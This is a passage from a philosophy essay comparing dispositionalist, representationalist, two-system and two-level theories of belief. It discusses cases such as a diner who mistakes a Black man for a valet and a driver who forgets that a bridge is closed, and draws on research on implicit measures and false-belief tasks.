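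The distracted judge is a more convincing example of a believer. Suppose one of the false statements was that the robber had threatened to hurt someone, and the judge gave the robber a longer sentence because of it. If the judge mentions the threat when explaining the sentence, and would be surprised to learn that it never happened, a dispositionalist can agree that the judge believes it. If the judge says at once that this part of the report was false, he has only some of the dispositions that go with believing it, and is at most in between believing and not believing.

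A dispositionalist will not accept that undistracted readers believed every false statement for a moment. A reader who rejects a statement within a fraction of a second has no time to do, feel or conclude much of what a believer would. Schwitzgebel is willing to say that people may have contradictory representations if the evidence supports it, but he does not count a representation as a belief.

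### Whether dispositions explain behaviour

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions do not explain what people do. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and Nadia's tendency to go to the fridge similarly takes effect only when something in her mind triggers it, such as retrieving a representation of the milk.

A dispositionalist might say that whatever underlies the tendency is the cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that if this is a state of Nadia's brain, we could not use it to explain why people who share a belief behave alike, because nobody has found a kind of brain state that goes with a particular belief. If it is psychological, they think the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and then the dispositionalist has more or less accepted their view. Saying that beliefs cause nothing would not help, because Schwitzgebel agrees that people use beliefs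 as premises, and drawing an inference is a causal process.

But many different psychological structures, rather than a single representation of the milk, might together produce Nadia's trip to the fridge and her answer to her flatmate, as in Schwitzgebel's comparison with extraversion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree with part of that comparison. They say that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that she will not leave dirty dishes in the sink, but her conscientiousness is not part of the mechanism that makes her wash them. They think that beliefs, unlike personality traits, are part of the mechanism that produces behavior.

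One piece of evidence is that people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups are looking for the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how they represent the task, since the second group has to deal with a "not". A dispositionalist can list slowness among the dispositions of people who believe they must find the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, but that does not explain why they are slow.

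This is good evidence that people represent an instruction in something like the words they heard. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in general, because a person may never have put a belief into words. Nadia, for example, put her milk in the fridge but may never have described this to herself.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also appeal to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a very boring task, and then asked them to tell others it was fun. People paid $1 to do this later said they had liked the task more than people paid $20 said they had. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but those paid $1 had lied for almost nothing. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe the task had been fun.

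The same process could explain why Geraldine, who has suspicions about her own son, criticises a friend whose child smokes marijuana in Schwitzgebel's example. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the friend's situation activates both of Geraldine's beliefs about her son, and that she relieves the discomfort by judging the friend harshly. Schwitzgebel describes the same behaviour without saying what causes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is more informative, if it is right, but it requires only that beliefs are causes, not that they have the form of sentences.

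Schwitzgebel agrees that explanatory depth is a virtue when the explanation has support. He objects to a strong form of representationalism, on which believing something always or typically requires a stored representation with exactly that content. He says psychologists have good evidence that the visual system represents motion in different parts of the visual field, but no comparable evidence for ordinary beliefs. He could accept that such a representation happens to be present whenever someone believes something, but not that it is part of what belief is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find this compromise unstable, because if representations explain what beliefs do, they see no reason to deny that beliefs consist of them.

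The strong view also has trouble with how many things people believe. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. She cannot have stored a separate sentence for every number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that she literally believes only what she has stored, and infers the rest when somebody asks. They propose to find out which is which by timing her, since an inference should usually take longer than retrieving a stored belief. (They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because remembering an old password can take longer than working out something new.)

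Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar distinction about forgetting. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. For some time he could pick it out from a list but not recall it, and he thinks he was then in between believing and not believing that this was the man's name. They can say that he still had the name stored but had become worse at retrieving it. Both descriptions allow for gradual change, but only theirs raises the question of whether he lost the name or just his access to it.

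This precision has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what people believe in the ordinary sense. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that a serious representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". Most of us would say without hesitation that Nadia believes there are fewer than 127 planets, and we would not change our minds if a psychologist showed that she needed an extra fraction of a second to work it out.

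## The diner, the valet and the one-system alternative

Attributing a belief is harder when the person would deny having it. Joshua Mugg gives an example in *Precis of “From Human Reasoning to Belief”*, a summary of his 2026 book. A man who calls himself an egalitarian walks out of an expensive restaurant in the southern United States. Two men in suits, one white and one Black, are standing by the valet stand. The diner hands his keys to the Black man, taking him for the valet. Did the diner believe the man was a valet?

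The case involves two possible beliefs, one about this man's job and a more general one, perhaps that Black men at expensive restaurants usually work there. The diner can believe in equality and still be wrong about a stranger's job, but his egalitarianism conflicts with the general belief, which is the one he would deny.

A single evening cannot show that race influenced the diner's choice, because the Black man may have been closer to the stand. We would have to watch the diner on other evenings, with the two men's positions swapped. Suppose we do, and he keeps choosing the Black man.

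### An association or a contradictory belief

On a two-system reading, the sight of a Black man near the stand automatically brings service jobs to the diner's mind, through an association learned over the years. This Type 1 process guides his action. His belief is what he concludes when he thinks about the matter, and this time he did not think before he acted. Gendler would probably call the association part of an alief.

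Deliberation might not have made the diner's judgement any fairer. Evans and Stanovich complain that social psychologists have often blamed Type 1 processing for stereotyping and credited Type 2 processing with fair judgement, when either type can produce either result. The diner might have stopped to think and still concluded that the Black man was the safer guess.

On the other reading, the diner has contradictory general beliefs, stored in separate fragments. He retrieves "you can't tell a man's job from his race" in a conversation about politics and "Black men here usually work here" at the valet stand. Both beliefs could survive because he never considers them together, as with David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street. Mugg, who thinks that people's beliefs are fragmented by subject, applies the idea to a father in the Gospel of Mark who begs Jesus to heal his child and cries, "I believe,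 help my unbelief!" According to Mugg, some of the father's fragments contain the belief that Jesus can heal the child, and others contain a contradictory belief.

We could try to distinguish the readings by telling the diner that all of this restaurant's valets are white. If he had been relying on a belief about who works there, this should change whom he gives his keys to. If an association was responsible, he may still start to hold them out to the Black man, and stop only if he has time to think. A repeated mistake would not settle the question, because people also cling to beliefs against the evidence. A quick and lasting change would be stronger evidence that he had relied on a belief, because an association built up over years should not vanish after one sentence.

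### What tests of implicit attitudes show

Psychologists call an evaluation or stereotype an "implicit attitude" if it affects a person's quick reactions, whether or not she would report it. The most widely used test is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. A version for the diner might first assign Black faces and words for service jobs to one key, and white faces and words for guests to the other. It would then swap the pairings. If he sorted faster with the first arrangement, a psychologist would conclude that he associated Black people with service jobs. Tests of this kind are called implicit measures, and questionnaires that ask people what they think are called explicit measures.

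If such an association causes mistakes like the diner's, weakening it should make them less common. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test this. The procedures changed implicit measures, but the effects were often smaller than 0.30 in *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that about 62 percent of the people who went through a procedure score beyond the average of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the procedure had no effect.

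The procedures had even less effect on questionnaire answers, and Forscher and colleagues call the changes in behaviour trivial. Changes in the implicit measures did not account for these changes in behaviour.

This is awkward for anyone who explains the diner's behaviour by the association the test detects. But most of the studies used a single short session, which is little compared with a lifetime of experience, and a small shift in an attitude might not visibly change what people do. The studies also covered much more than race. *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* (Lai, 2018) lists self-esteem, personality and moral identity among the things they measured, so the average may not hold for every stereotype.

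The procedures that worked best included giving people goals, taxing their mental resources and repeatedly pairing concepts. If the tests detected only Type 1 processes, which by definition need little working memory, taxing people's mental resources should have made little difference. A person's score seems to depend partly on how well she controls her responses during the test, so we cannot treat it as a direct measure of her Type 1 processing.

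Mugg adds that different implicit measures do not correlate well with one another and that researchers can easily manipulate them. If the diner had one hidden attitude towards Black men, tests of it ought to agree. They might disagree because each is imprecise, or because they measure different things. The second possibility fits Evans and Stanovich's view that Type 1 processes are a mixed collection. Either way, it would be rash to conclude from one test what the diner really believes.

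Comparing how people respond to good and bad arguments is a better way to tell an association from a belief. Suppose one group hears a good argument that race is no guide to who works at a restaurant, and another hears a bad argument that mentions the same people and jobs equally often. A belief should change more in response to the good argument, whereas an association should respond only to how often the ideas occur together. Mandelbaum's example of the celebrity's washed clothing suggests that some states that people do not admit to can take part in inferences. The success of pairing concepts in Forscher and colleagues' analysis is ambiguous evidence for associations, because someone who sees many pictures of Black restaurant owners also gains a reason to change her mind about who owns restaurants.

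### Features that come apart

The two-system reading also assumes that there are two kinds of processing that could produce the diner's reactions. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), doubt that there are, mainly because the features said to distinguish the two kinds do not always occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer point out that six either-or features, such as fast or slow, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If there were exactly two kinds of thinking, each with a fixed set of features, only two of those combinations would occur.

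Some of the other 62 are easy to find. According to the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, most of the examples in this table come from Mugg (2015), *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, and the bat-and-ball example comes from David Melnikoff and John Bargh.

| What someone does | Feature usually given to Type 1 | Feature usually given to Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spots a grammatical mistake | Fast | Follows rules |
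| Sleeps on a decision | Unconscious | Slow |
| Picks a system of logic, after years of practice, and reasons with it | Fast | Controlled |
| Thinks of "10 cents" for the price of the ball | Uncontrollable | Intentional |

The last example needs some explanation. Nobody thinks of 10 cents just because they hear the problem. They have to be trying to solve it, so in that sense the process is intentional. But they cannot choose which number comes to mind. (Melnikoff and Bargh go too far in saying that no experiment has made people think of any other number first, because some people think of 5 cents, but those people do not choose their first answer either.)

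Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together, and that there are good reasons to think they are unrelated. They want psychologists to give up the division of thinking into two types altogether.

Evans and Stanovich reply that the critics have set an impossible standard, since no theory in psychology predicts that features will always go together. They say their theory needs only one feature that always separates the two kinds of processing. They also say that critics mistake styles of deliberation for types of processing, because a person can follow a rule carefully, casually or anywhere in between and still be using Type 2 processing. They and several colleagues, including Gordon Pennycook, told Melnikoff and Bargh that the long list of features was out of date and had little to do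 with current research.

Melnikoff and Bargh answered by quoting their opponents, who in papers from 2013 to 2017 had described Type 1 processing as fast, undemanding and often associative, and Type 2 processing as slow and effortful. The quotations make it harder to call the whole issue irrelevant, though they don't show that Evans and Stanovich were inconsistent, because the two had always said that some features tend to occur together.

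### Mugg's dilemma

Mugg raises a similar objection using an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who is deeply concerned about discrimination, and many say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

If Evans and Stanovich explain the error using only the features that define Type 1 processing for them, autonomy and little need for working memory, they might explain why people's first answer comes to mind so easily, and why they keep it if they never deliberate. But those features don't explain why the answer is "feminist bank teller". Evans and Stanovich could add that the description fits the stereotype of a feminist, or that people associate it with feminists. But then they are assuming that Type 1 processing is associative or uses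 rules of thumb, and Evans himself has argued that automatic processes need not have either feature. So a revised two-system theory either explains too little or goes back to the list of features it was supposed to replace.

Likewise, calling the diner's reaction automatic may explain why he did not check it, but not why he picked the Black man.

A defender could reply that the division was meant to explain what happens when people are busy or in a hurry, and not the content of their answers, which comes from what they have learned. This is reasonable, and it also answers Melnikoff and Bargh's complaint that a theory with only one defining feature could not predict anything. If correcting a first reaction takes working memory, a diner trying to remember a phone number should make the mistake more often. But a defender who says this concedes that we cannot use the division to tell whether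 the diner's first reaction came from an association or from a stored belief, which is what we wanted to know.

Mugg has another objection, which he credits to Sloman. Laughing when tickled is automatic and needs no working memory, so the revised definition counts it as Type 1 processing, though it is not thinking of any sort. Mugg proposes to call a process reasoning only if the person reaches the response by an inference. By that test, the diner was reasoning, however quickly, if he inferred from the man's race and position that the man was the valet, but not if the sight of the man merely made him hold out his keys.

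### One system with many settings

Mugg proposes instead that people have one reasoning system that works in many different ways, like a soundboard, the desk a sound engineer uses to mix music. Each pair of features on the old list becomes a separate control. Some controls are switches, such as whether an inference is deductive or inductive, and others are sliders, such as how fast or how conscious it is. Changing one control does not automatically change the others, so we should expect the odd combinations in the table. In Mugg's 2015 version, working memory is not a control, because how much of it a person needs depends on how the controls are set.

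His main example is a late train to Brussels. He has a tight connection there to the last train of the night to Antwerp.

| Run | How he reasons | What he reasons from | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quickly | His train is late and the connection is tight | He will miss it |
| 2 | By calculation | The time, the minutes left to Brussels and the five minutes he needs to change platforms | He will just make it |
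| 3 | By looking for a likely explanation | Whatever has delayed his train may have delayed others | The Antwerp train may be late too |
| 4 | From experience | He has often worried about connections, and usually made them | He will probably make it |

For run 2, we can imagine that it is 9:10 and his train is 22 minutes from Brussels. He will arrive at 9:32 and reach the platform at 9:37, in time to catch a 9:40 train.

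His situation sets the controls for the first run. The wording of a problem, the time available and a person's habits of thought can all set them. Mugg needs something outside the reasoning system to make the first settings, because if people had to reason about how to reason, they would first have to reason about that, and so on without end. After the first run, Mugg can accept the conclusion or try again, perhaps with a different setting or another belief. Here he tries again because he does not like the answer.

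A sceptic might say that run 1 is Type 1 processing and run 2 is Type 2, which would be a natural description if these were the only runs. Run 4 is harder to classify, because recalling past journeys may be slow and conscious even though the rule of thumb it supports is simple. Mugg's account does not require us to classify it.

### What the diner believed

Mugg says that the diner did believe the man was a valet, although he may not have been aware of believing it. The diner quickly reached this conclusion from the valet stand, the man's race and whatever he had learned to expect, and he acted on it without running the process again. For Mugg, a belief is a state that settles a question for someone, can be true or false, and is available for many inferences. The diner's state seems to qualify, since he would presumably have concluded that his car was about to arrive and might have started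 looking for a tip.

A dispositionalist can reach the same verdict without any theory of reasoning. The diner handed over his keys, expected to get his car, and would have been surprised if the man had walked away. For a few seconds, he had most of the dispositions of someone who took the man for a valet. Two-system theorists can accept this too, because their theory allows Type 1 processing to produce beliefs.

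It is harder to tell whether the diner has a general belief about Black men. If he often mistakes Black guests for staff and is surprised to hear that one of them owns the restaurant, Mugg could say that the diner has a belief about Black men in one fragment of his mind that contradicts the belief he professes, which is in another. A dispositionalist would say that he is in between believing and not believing what he professes. Both would want to know much more about him than what happened at the valet stand.

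His own explanation may not help much. In *Commentary on “From Human Reasoning to Belief”*, Walker points out that running the process again need not bring people closer to the truth. She cites Mugg's own comparison with scientists who keep reanalysing their data until they get a significant result. Mugg's other example in the book is a man who has given up dairy for his allergic daughter and reasons his way to the belief that almond cheese is just as much real cheese as any other. The embarrassed diner could similarly go over the scene until he concluded, and sincerely believed, that he would have given his keys to whoever was closest. Mugg accepts Walker's point in his *Response to Commentators*, but thinks the diner would have done better if he had asked himself why he took the man for a valet.

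### Two soundboards

In *Comments on “From Human Reasoning to Belief”*, Rumana objects that Mugg argues against a version of two-system theory that is too easy to refute. Psychologists who test two-system theories use very simple models, with fixed settings and a straightforward link between each setting and the response, because a simple model can fail a test. Mugg treats these simplifications as if they were meant literally. Rumana says that if Mugg can use a soundboard, a two-system theorist can use two, and could then explain everything that Mugg explains with one, including why implicit measures are so easy to manipulate.

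Rumana also thinks that a soundboard has so many possible settings that no single experiment could show that people do not have one. She does not consider this a fatal objection, because broad theories are judged by a whole body of research. She also gives Mugg a better argument than the ones he relies on. If one soundboard is as flexible as he says, it is unclear why anyone would need a second, so two-system theorists must give a reason.

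Mugg replies that some philosophers and psychologists do take the simple models literally, and that a theory with two soundboards would be quite different from any existing theory. He also says that a theory need only be testable against a particular rival, and he proposes a test against De Neys's model. The test depends on his claim in the book that one system cannot produce contradictory beliefs at the same moment. Storing contradictory beliefs in separate fragments is consistent with this claim, but reaching both conclusions at once would violate it. Rumana agrees that this would point to two reasoning processes, not just two stores of belief.

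The experiment has three steps:

1. People try problems like the one about Linda, and the researchers keep only those who give the tempting wrong answer.
2. Half of them, group A, learn why it is wrong and now give the right answer. The others, group B, have a lesson on something unrelated.
3. Everyone takes a test of mental tiredness, such as the Stroop task.

If the tempting answer keeps coming back while people give the right one, group A should have to keep overriding it and end up more tired. If a single process has just reached a new conclusion, there is no second belief to override.

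A difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because group A has to apply a new method to a difficult problem, which may be tiring even if no other process is at work. This kind of mental tiredness has also proved hard to reproduce in large studies, so if the groups scored the same, the test might have missed the difference. Even if the wrong answer came back, it might be only a weak intuition, like the one Omar may have had for 5 cents, rather than a belief. The experiment would need to show that people in group A were drawing conclusions from both answers.

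### Who works the controls

Mugg wants the person to be the one who works the soundboard. He thinks people can control some of their reasoning about as well as they can control a basketball shot. Although they cannot simply choose what to believe, they can choose to think again, and he uses this to answer those who say we cannot hold people responsible for their beliefs.

In *DJ Homunculus*, Curry doubts that the person is in charge. Mugg allows that separate mechanisms might determine whether to run the process again, which settings to change and which further beliefs to bring in. He does so to avoid putting a little reasoner in the head who would need a soundboard of her own. But the simpler and more independent these mechanisms are, the less their combined work looks like a choice the diner makes.

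Mugg answers that this would prove too much. Scientists could also break down a man's control over drinking a glass of beer into several simple mechanisms, and he would still be drinking it voluntarily. Perhaps the person's control just consists of those mechanisms working together. Curry agrees that this is possible, but asks what reason the soundboard gives us to think that forming a belief is as voluntary as taking a shot. Mugg's comparison with beer does not supply one, because we knew that drinking was voluntary before anyone looked for the mechanisms.

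If Curry is right, it may be unfair to blame the diner for what he thought as he left the restaurant. He would still have thought it, since people form many beliefs without choosing to, including most of those they get from looking around.

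## The forgetful driver and belief on two levels

Schwitzgebel imagines a driver, Ben, who fails to act on a belief that he would readily state, whereas the diner acted on one that he would have denied. Ben reads an email saying the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he will have to go another way. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual, and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after. He also forgets to leave extra time for the journey, and he persuades his wife to pick up the dry cleaning even though his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

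Schwitzgebel thinks that Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. But Ben's wife might well say, "You know the bridge is closed", and most philosophers hold that people believe whatever they know. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows it but denies that knowledge requires belief. He regards knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency, so Ben can have the capacity to get the answer right without tending to act on it.

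*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* instead attributes two "belief-like states" to Ben, one underlying what he says and consciously judges and the other underlying how he drives. It asks which of them is a belief, whereas Keith Frankish's theory implies that both could be.

### Basic beliefs and superbeliefs

Frankish, in *Mind and Supermind* (2004), argues that the everyday word "belief" covers two kinds of state. He compares it with "memory", which psychologists have divided into short-term memory, memory for skills and several other kinds. In ordinary life people mostly want to predict and explain what others do, so they have had little need to separate the two kinds of belief.

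| | Basic belief | Superbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | No | Yes |
| Strength | Comes in degrees | All or nothing |
| How people form it | Passively | Actively, by adopting it |
| Language | Not needed | Often involved |

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* mentions a baseball fielder who runs to the right place to catch a ball but could not say where it will land. On Frankish's theory, he would have a basic belief about where the ball is going but no superbelief. Before the email arrived, Ben probably had only a basic belief that the bridge was open, because he had never had reason to think about it. When he read the email and thought, "The bridge is closed, so I'll have to go round", he formed a superbelief.

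### Opinion and acceptance

Frankish built his theory from two older ideas. Dennett distinguished beliefs, which guide behaviour in general and which animals can also have, from opinions, which depend on language. In Dennett's view, someone who forms an opinion adopts a policy about what to say. Frankish thinks this makes the role of opinions too small, because Dennett gives them no direct part in reasoning or guiding action.

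L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps fill this gap. *Mind and Supermind* follows Cohen in defining acceptance as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something, which means using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. People can accept things they do not believe. In a review also titled *Mind and Supermind*, Murphy (2005) gives the example of lawyers who accept that their clients are innocent even when nobody could believe it.

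For Frankish, a superbelief is an acceptance that the person holds with high confidence and uses in her reasoning generally. A lawyer may assume that her client is innocent when she plans her closing speech, but not when she decides whether to lend him her car. If so, she has no superbelief that he is innocent. Ben, by contrast, would take the bridge's closure into account in planning any journey if he thought of it.

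### How one level supports the other

A policy needs something to keep it going. Frankish's answer is that a person's policies consist of her basic beliefs and desires. Suppose that for once Ben remembers the closure:

1. He reads the email, and his basic confidence that the bridge is closed rises without any decision on his part.
2. He says to himself, "The bridge is closed", and means to reason from this from now on. He now has a basic belief that he has committed himself to this premise, and a basic desire to keep to his commitments.
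3. At breakfast he wonders when to leave. The basic belief and desire prompt him to recall the premise and ask what follows from it.
4. He concludes that he should take the ring road, and tells himself that he will.
5. He now has a basic belief that he has decided to take the ring road, and a basic desire to do what he has decided. Together they lead him to turn off before the bridge.

We could say that Ben turned off because he believed the bridge was closed. We could also say that he turned off because he believed he had decided to, and wanted to carry out his decision. According to Frankish, these explanations do not compete, because they describe the same person at different levels of organisation. Similarly, a club can raise its fees because the old fees no longer cover the rent, and also because most of its members voted for the increase.

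On mornings when Ben forgets, he never reaches step 3. He can drive to work without planning the journey, so nothing prompts him to recall the premise, and he follows his usual route. Frankish explains weakness of will as a conflict between levels of one mind, not between two agents inside one person, and he could explain Ben's mistake the same way. At the higher level, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, because he still has his policy and has only failed to apply it. At the lower level, he seems to believe that it is open.

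### Whether two levels are enough

Frankish treats basic beliefs as behavioural dispositions, and Ben's dispositions are mixed. Schwitzgebel suggests that Ben might, without deliberating, take the correct route if the car in front made the turn and go straight on towards the bridge if it did not. Schwitzgebel uses this detail against Fred Sommers, who also distinguishes two kinds of belief: taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal can, and taking a proposition to be true. The same difficulty arises for Frankish, because even if we set aside everything Ben says about the bridge, his driving does not clearly show what he believes.

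Since basic beliefs come in degrees, Frankish could say that Ben is about 50 percent confident that the bridge is open. But someone with that much doubt would probably check before setting out, and Ben does not hesitate.

The dry cleaning raises a problem at the higher level, because Ben was consciously planning his chores and his policy should have supplied a premise. He could have the policy and still lapse once, but if his plans for the rest of the month hardly ever took the closure into account, he would have little more than a readiness to say "closed" when asked. That would be closer to an opinion in Dennett's sense than to a superbelief. So in-between cases can occur at both levels, and with Frankish's theory we still need to describe Ben's dispositions in detail.

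### What the person does and what the parts do

In 1969 Dennett distinguished two levels at which we can explain behaviour. Personal-level explanations are about the whole person, who feels pain or tries to remember a phone number, while subpersonal explanations are about her parts. For example, when Ben sees that the lorry ahead is close, his visual system, rather than Ben himself, has computed the distance, partly from small differences between the images in his two eyes.

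Many two-system theorists place the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 processing at the subpersonal level. They think deliberation uses mechanisms that intuition does not. Evans, for example, has proposed that there may be several Type 2 systems, all of which require working memory. Frankish thinks instead that deliberation is something the whole person does, using largely the same mechanisms as intuition but in an organised sequence.

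Frankish uses long division as an example. To divide 952 by 7, we ask how many sevens there are in 9, write down 1 and carry the remainder of 2. There are three sevens in 25, with 4 left over, and six in 42, so the answer is 136. Each of these answers comes to mind automatically, and the effort goes into breaking up the problem and keeping our place. Frankish suggests that all Type 2 processing works like this, usually with silent speech or mental images instead of figures on paper. He calls it a virtual system, by analogy with a computer that runs a program to imitate a different machine without new hardware.

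We can't determine which version is right from the effects of cognitive load. A separate mechanism for deliberation might need working memory, but a person doing long division also needs it to keep track of her place. Other findings count more strongly against one version or the other.

Forst and Glöckner's stock-picking experiment is hard to explain with separate mechanisms, because one model fitted most people whether or not they were told to reflect. The fast correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem also weaken the case for a special mechanism. Frankish can explain these answers, since he expects practice to make some deliberate procedures automatic. But he thinks De Neys goes too far in arguing that people could not know when to deliberate unless they already had both answers. They might also start deliberating because they had one doubtful answer, or none.

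The stock-picking result is awkward for Frankish too, because telling people to reflect did not lead more of them to break the problem into steps. He also holds that people can usually report their deliberate reasoning, because they can recall the words and images it consisted of. Yet the people who turned over the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle defended their choices with logic that had probably played little part in them. Frankish can consistently reply that these people chose by intuition and deliberated only when they had to justify themselves. But if most conscious reasoning were justification after the fact, his higher level would explain much less of what people do.

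Evidence from people with language disorders could undermine only some versions of the theory. Peter Carruthers, a representationalist critic of Frankish, cites Rosemary Varley's research on scientific reasoning in severe agrammatic aphasia, a condition in which people lose most of their grammar. If people with this condition can still reason carefully, deliberation does not have to consist of silent sentences. It could still consist of images and diagrams, which Frankish allows.

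### Carruthers's objection

Carruthers agrees that conscious thinking consists of words and images that people produce in their own minds, but he denies that any of these are beliefs or decisions. Suppose Ben says to himself, "I'll take the ring road." If that sentence were his decision, it should settle what he will do without further reasoning. But by Frankish's own account, the sentence leads to action only with the help of the basic belief and desire in step 5. If Ben had no desire to do what he had decided, he would say the words and still drive to the bridge. So the real decision seems to be unconscious, with the conscious sentence as only one of its causes.

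Carruthers can make the same argument about belief. When Ben silently says, "The bridge is closed," he produces a sentence that other processes may or may not use. In his blog post *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, Carruthers claims that we can explain such reasoning "without requiring any contribution from conscious attitudes".

Frankish replies that the higher-level attitudes are virtual and partly made up of lower-level ones. On this view, Ben has finished reasoning about which road to take by step 5, and that step is how his answer takes effect. A promise works in a similar way. The words "I promise" bind a speaker only because people understand them and generally want to keep their word, but she still makes the promise when she says them. The words alone are not enough, since an actor who says them on stage promises nothing, and Frankish does not claim otherwise.

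This is a good reply for people who usually do what they tell themselves they will do, but it is less convincing for Ben. Carruthers could say that Ben's thought about going round settled nothing, since he drove to the bridge the next day. Frankish could answer that people often fail to carry out genuine decisions. We would need to know how often Ben's silent resolutions affect his plans and actions to choose between these descriptions. If they almost never did, it would be hard to call them decisions.

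The two philosophers also disagree about how Ben knows what he believes. Carruthers thinks people learn about their own beliefs by interpreting what they say, imagine and do, much as they interpret others. Frankish thinks that someone who sincerely says he believes the bridge is closed is making or renewing a commitment to that premise, rather than simply reporting a fact about himself, and this is why we normally take his word for it. He has no such authority about his basic beliefs. If Ben's wife has watched him leave at the usual time every morning, she may judge those better than he does.

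### Combining the two accounts of belief

Frankish gives what he calls an austere account of basic beliefs, in which they are only dispositions. He gives a rich account of superbeliefs, in which they are separate states that people can take up or drop one at a time, and each can help cause a particular conclusion. When the bridge reopens, Ben can drop that one premise and keep everything else he believes about the roads. Representationalists want stored sentences to work this way. But Frankish does not have to find a separate item in the brain for each superbelief, because superbeliefs consist of basic attitudes.

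The combination accounts well for a person who believes that there are eight planets. She can state this and reason from it, so it is a superbelief. She may never have considered whether there are fewer than 127, but she would be astonished to hear that there were more. A dispositionalist can therefore say that she has a basic belief that there are fewer than 127, without supposing that she has stored another sentence.

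Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that even automatic processes use sentence-like representations. If they are right that the mind applies modus ponens to a number people do not notice, the dispositions at the lower level may depend on such representations. Frankish can allow this, because he denies only that we refer to any subpersonal structures underlying basic beliefs when we say what someone believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably find this position as unstable as Schwitzgebel's similar compromise.

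Murphy doubts that beliefs divide so neatly. He says he can feel his confidence in a claim fall as he hears evidence against it and rise again when he thinks of an answer, so conscious beliefs seem to come in degrees. We also attribute unconscious beliefs to people without mentioning degrees. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* has another example that supports this doubt, a businessman who makes dozens of quick pronouncements about people every day, many of which he would reject on reflection. The pronouncements are conscious and he puts them into words, but he does not seem to have adopted them as a policy.

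Murphy also raises the paradox of the preface. Suppose an author is 99 percent sure of each of the 300 claims in her book, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that all the claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If she has a superbelief in every claim, she can use them all as premises and conclude that the book contains no mistakes, although she is about 95 percent sure that it does. Frankish accepts that we have to live with this tension. Murphy asks why, in that case, we should not keep the degrees of confidence and do without superbeliefs.

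One answer is that people cannot plan by degrees of confidence alone. Ben would never get to work if he had to weigh the chance that each road was open whenhe thought about his journey, so he has to treat some things as settled. This gives Frankish a good reason to distinguish using a premise from being confident of it. But it does not show that both should be called "belief", and Cohen, who used that word for only one of them, could accept this argument too.

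## How observers attribute false beliefs

Ben's wife had to infer his beliefs from what he said and where he drove. An observer like her can also think quickly or slowly, and her first impression of what someone believes may differ from her considered view.

Psychologists study how people attribute beliefs with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate, and the observer must say where he will look. She knows where the chocolate is, so she must set her own belief aside and answer from Maxi's false one. If his belief were true, she could answer correctly by saying where she would look.

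### What children say and where they look

Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, while many four-year-olds say he will look where he left it. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) describes this change as robust and well replicated. But when researchers recorded three-year-olds' eye movements in the same situation, the children seemed to expect the character to go where he had left the object, even though they said he would go to the other place.

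Infants also seemed to pass false-belief tests that asked them no questions. In one study, 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched in a place that did not fit her belief about where an object was, which researchers took as a sign of surprise. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 children of the same age. The toddlers evaluated people by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location led to an outcome those people did not intend.

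Adults, too, seem to track beliefs automatically in some tasks and only with effort in others. In one experiment, a bystander had a false belief about where a ball was. People who had to move a computer mouse to the ball veered towards the place where the bystander thought it was, although his belief had nothing to do with their task. People who had to keep track of his belief did not veer, but they started more slowly when it differed from their own.

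### A fast process that does without beliefs

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two ways of tracking what others think. Infants, children and adults share a fast and largely automatic process. A slower one develops later, with the help of language and self-control, and people use it when they have to talk or deliberate about beliefs. (Low, Butterfill and John Michael have since used children's data to challenge De Neys's model of how people switch to deliberation.)

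The two processes match Type 1 and Type 2 processing only roughly, because Low and colleagues allow that the fast process may place some demands on working memory.

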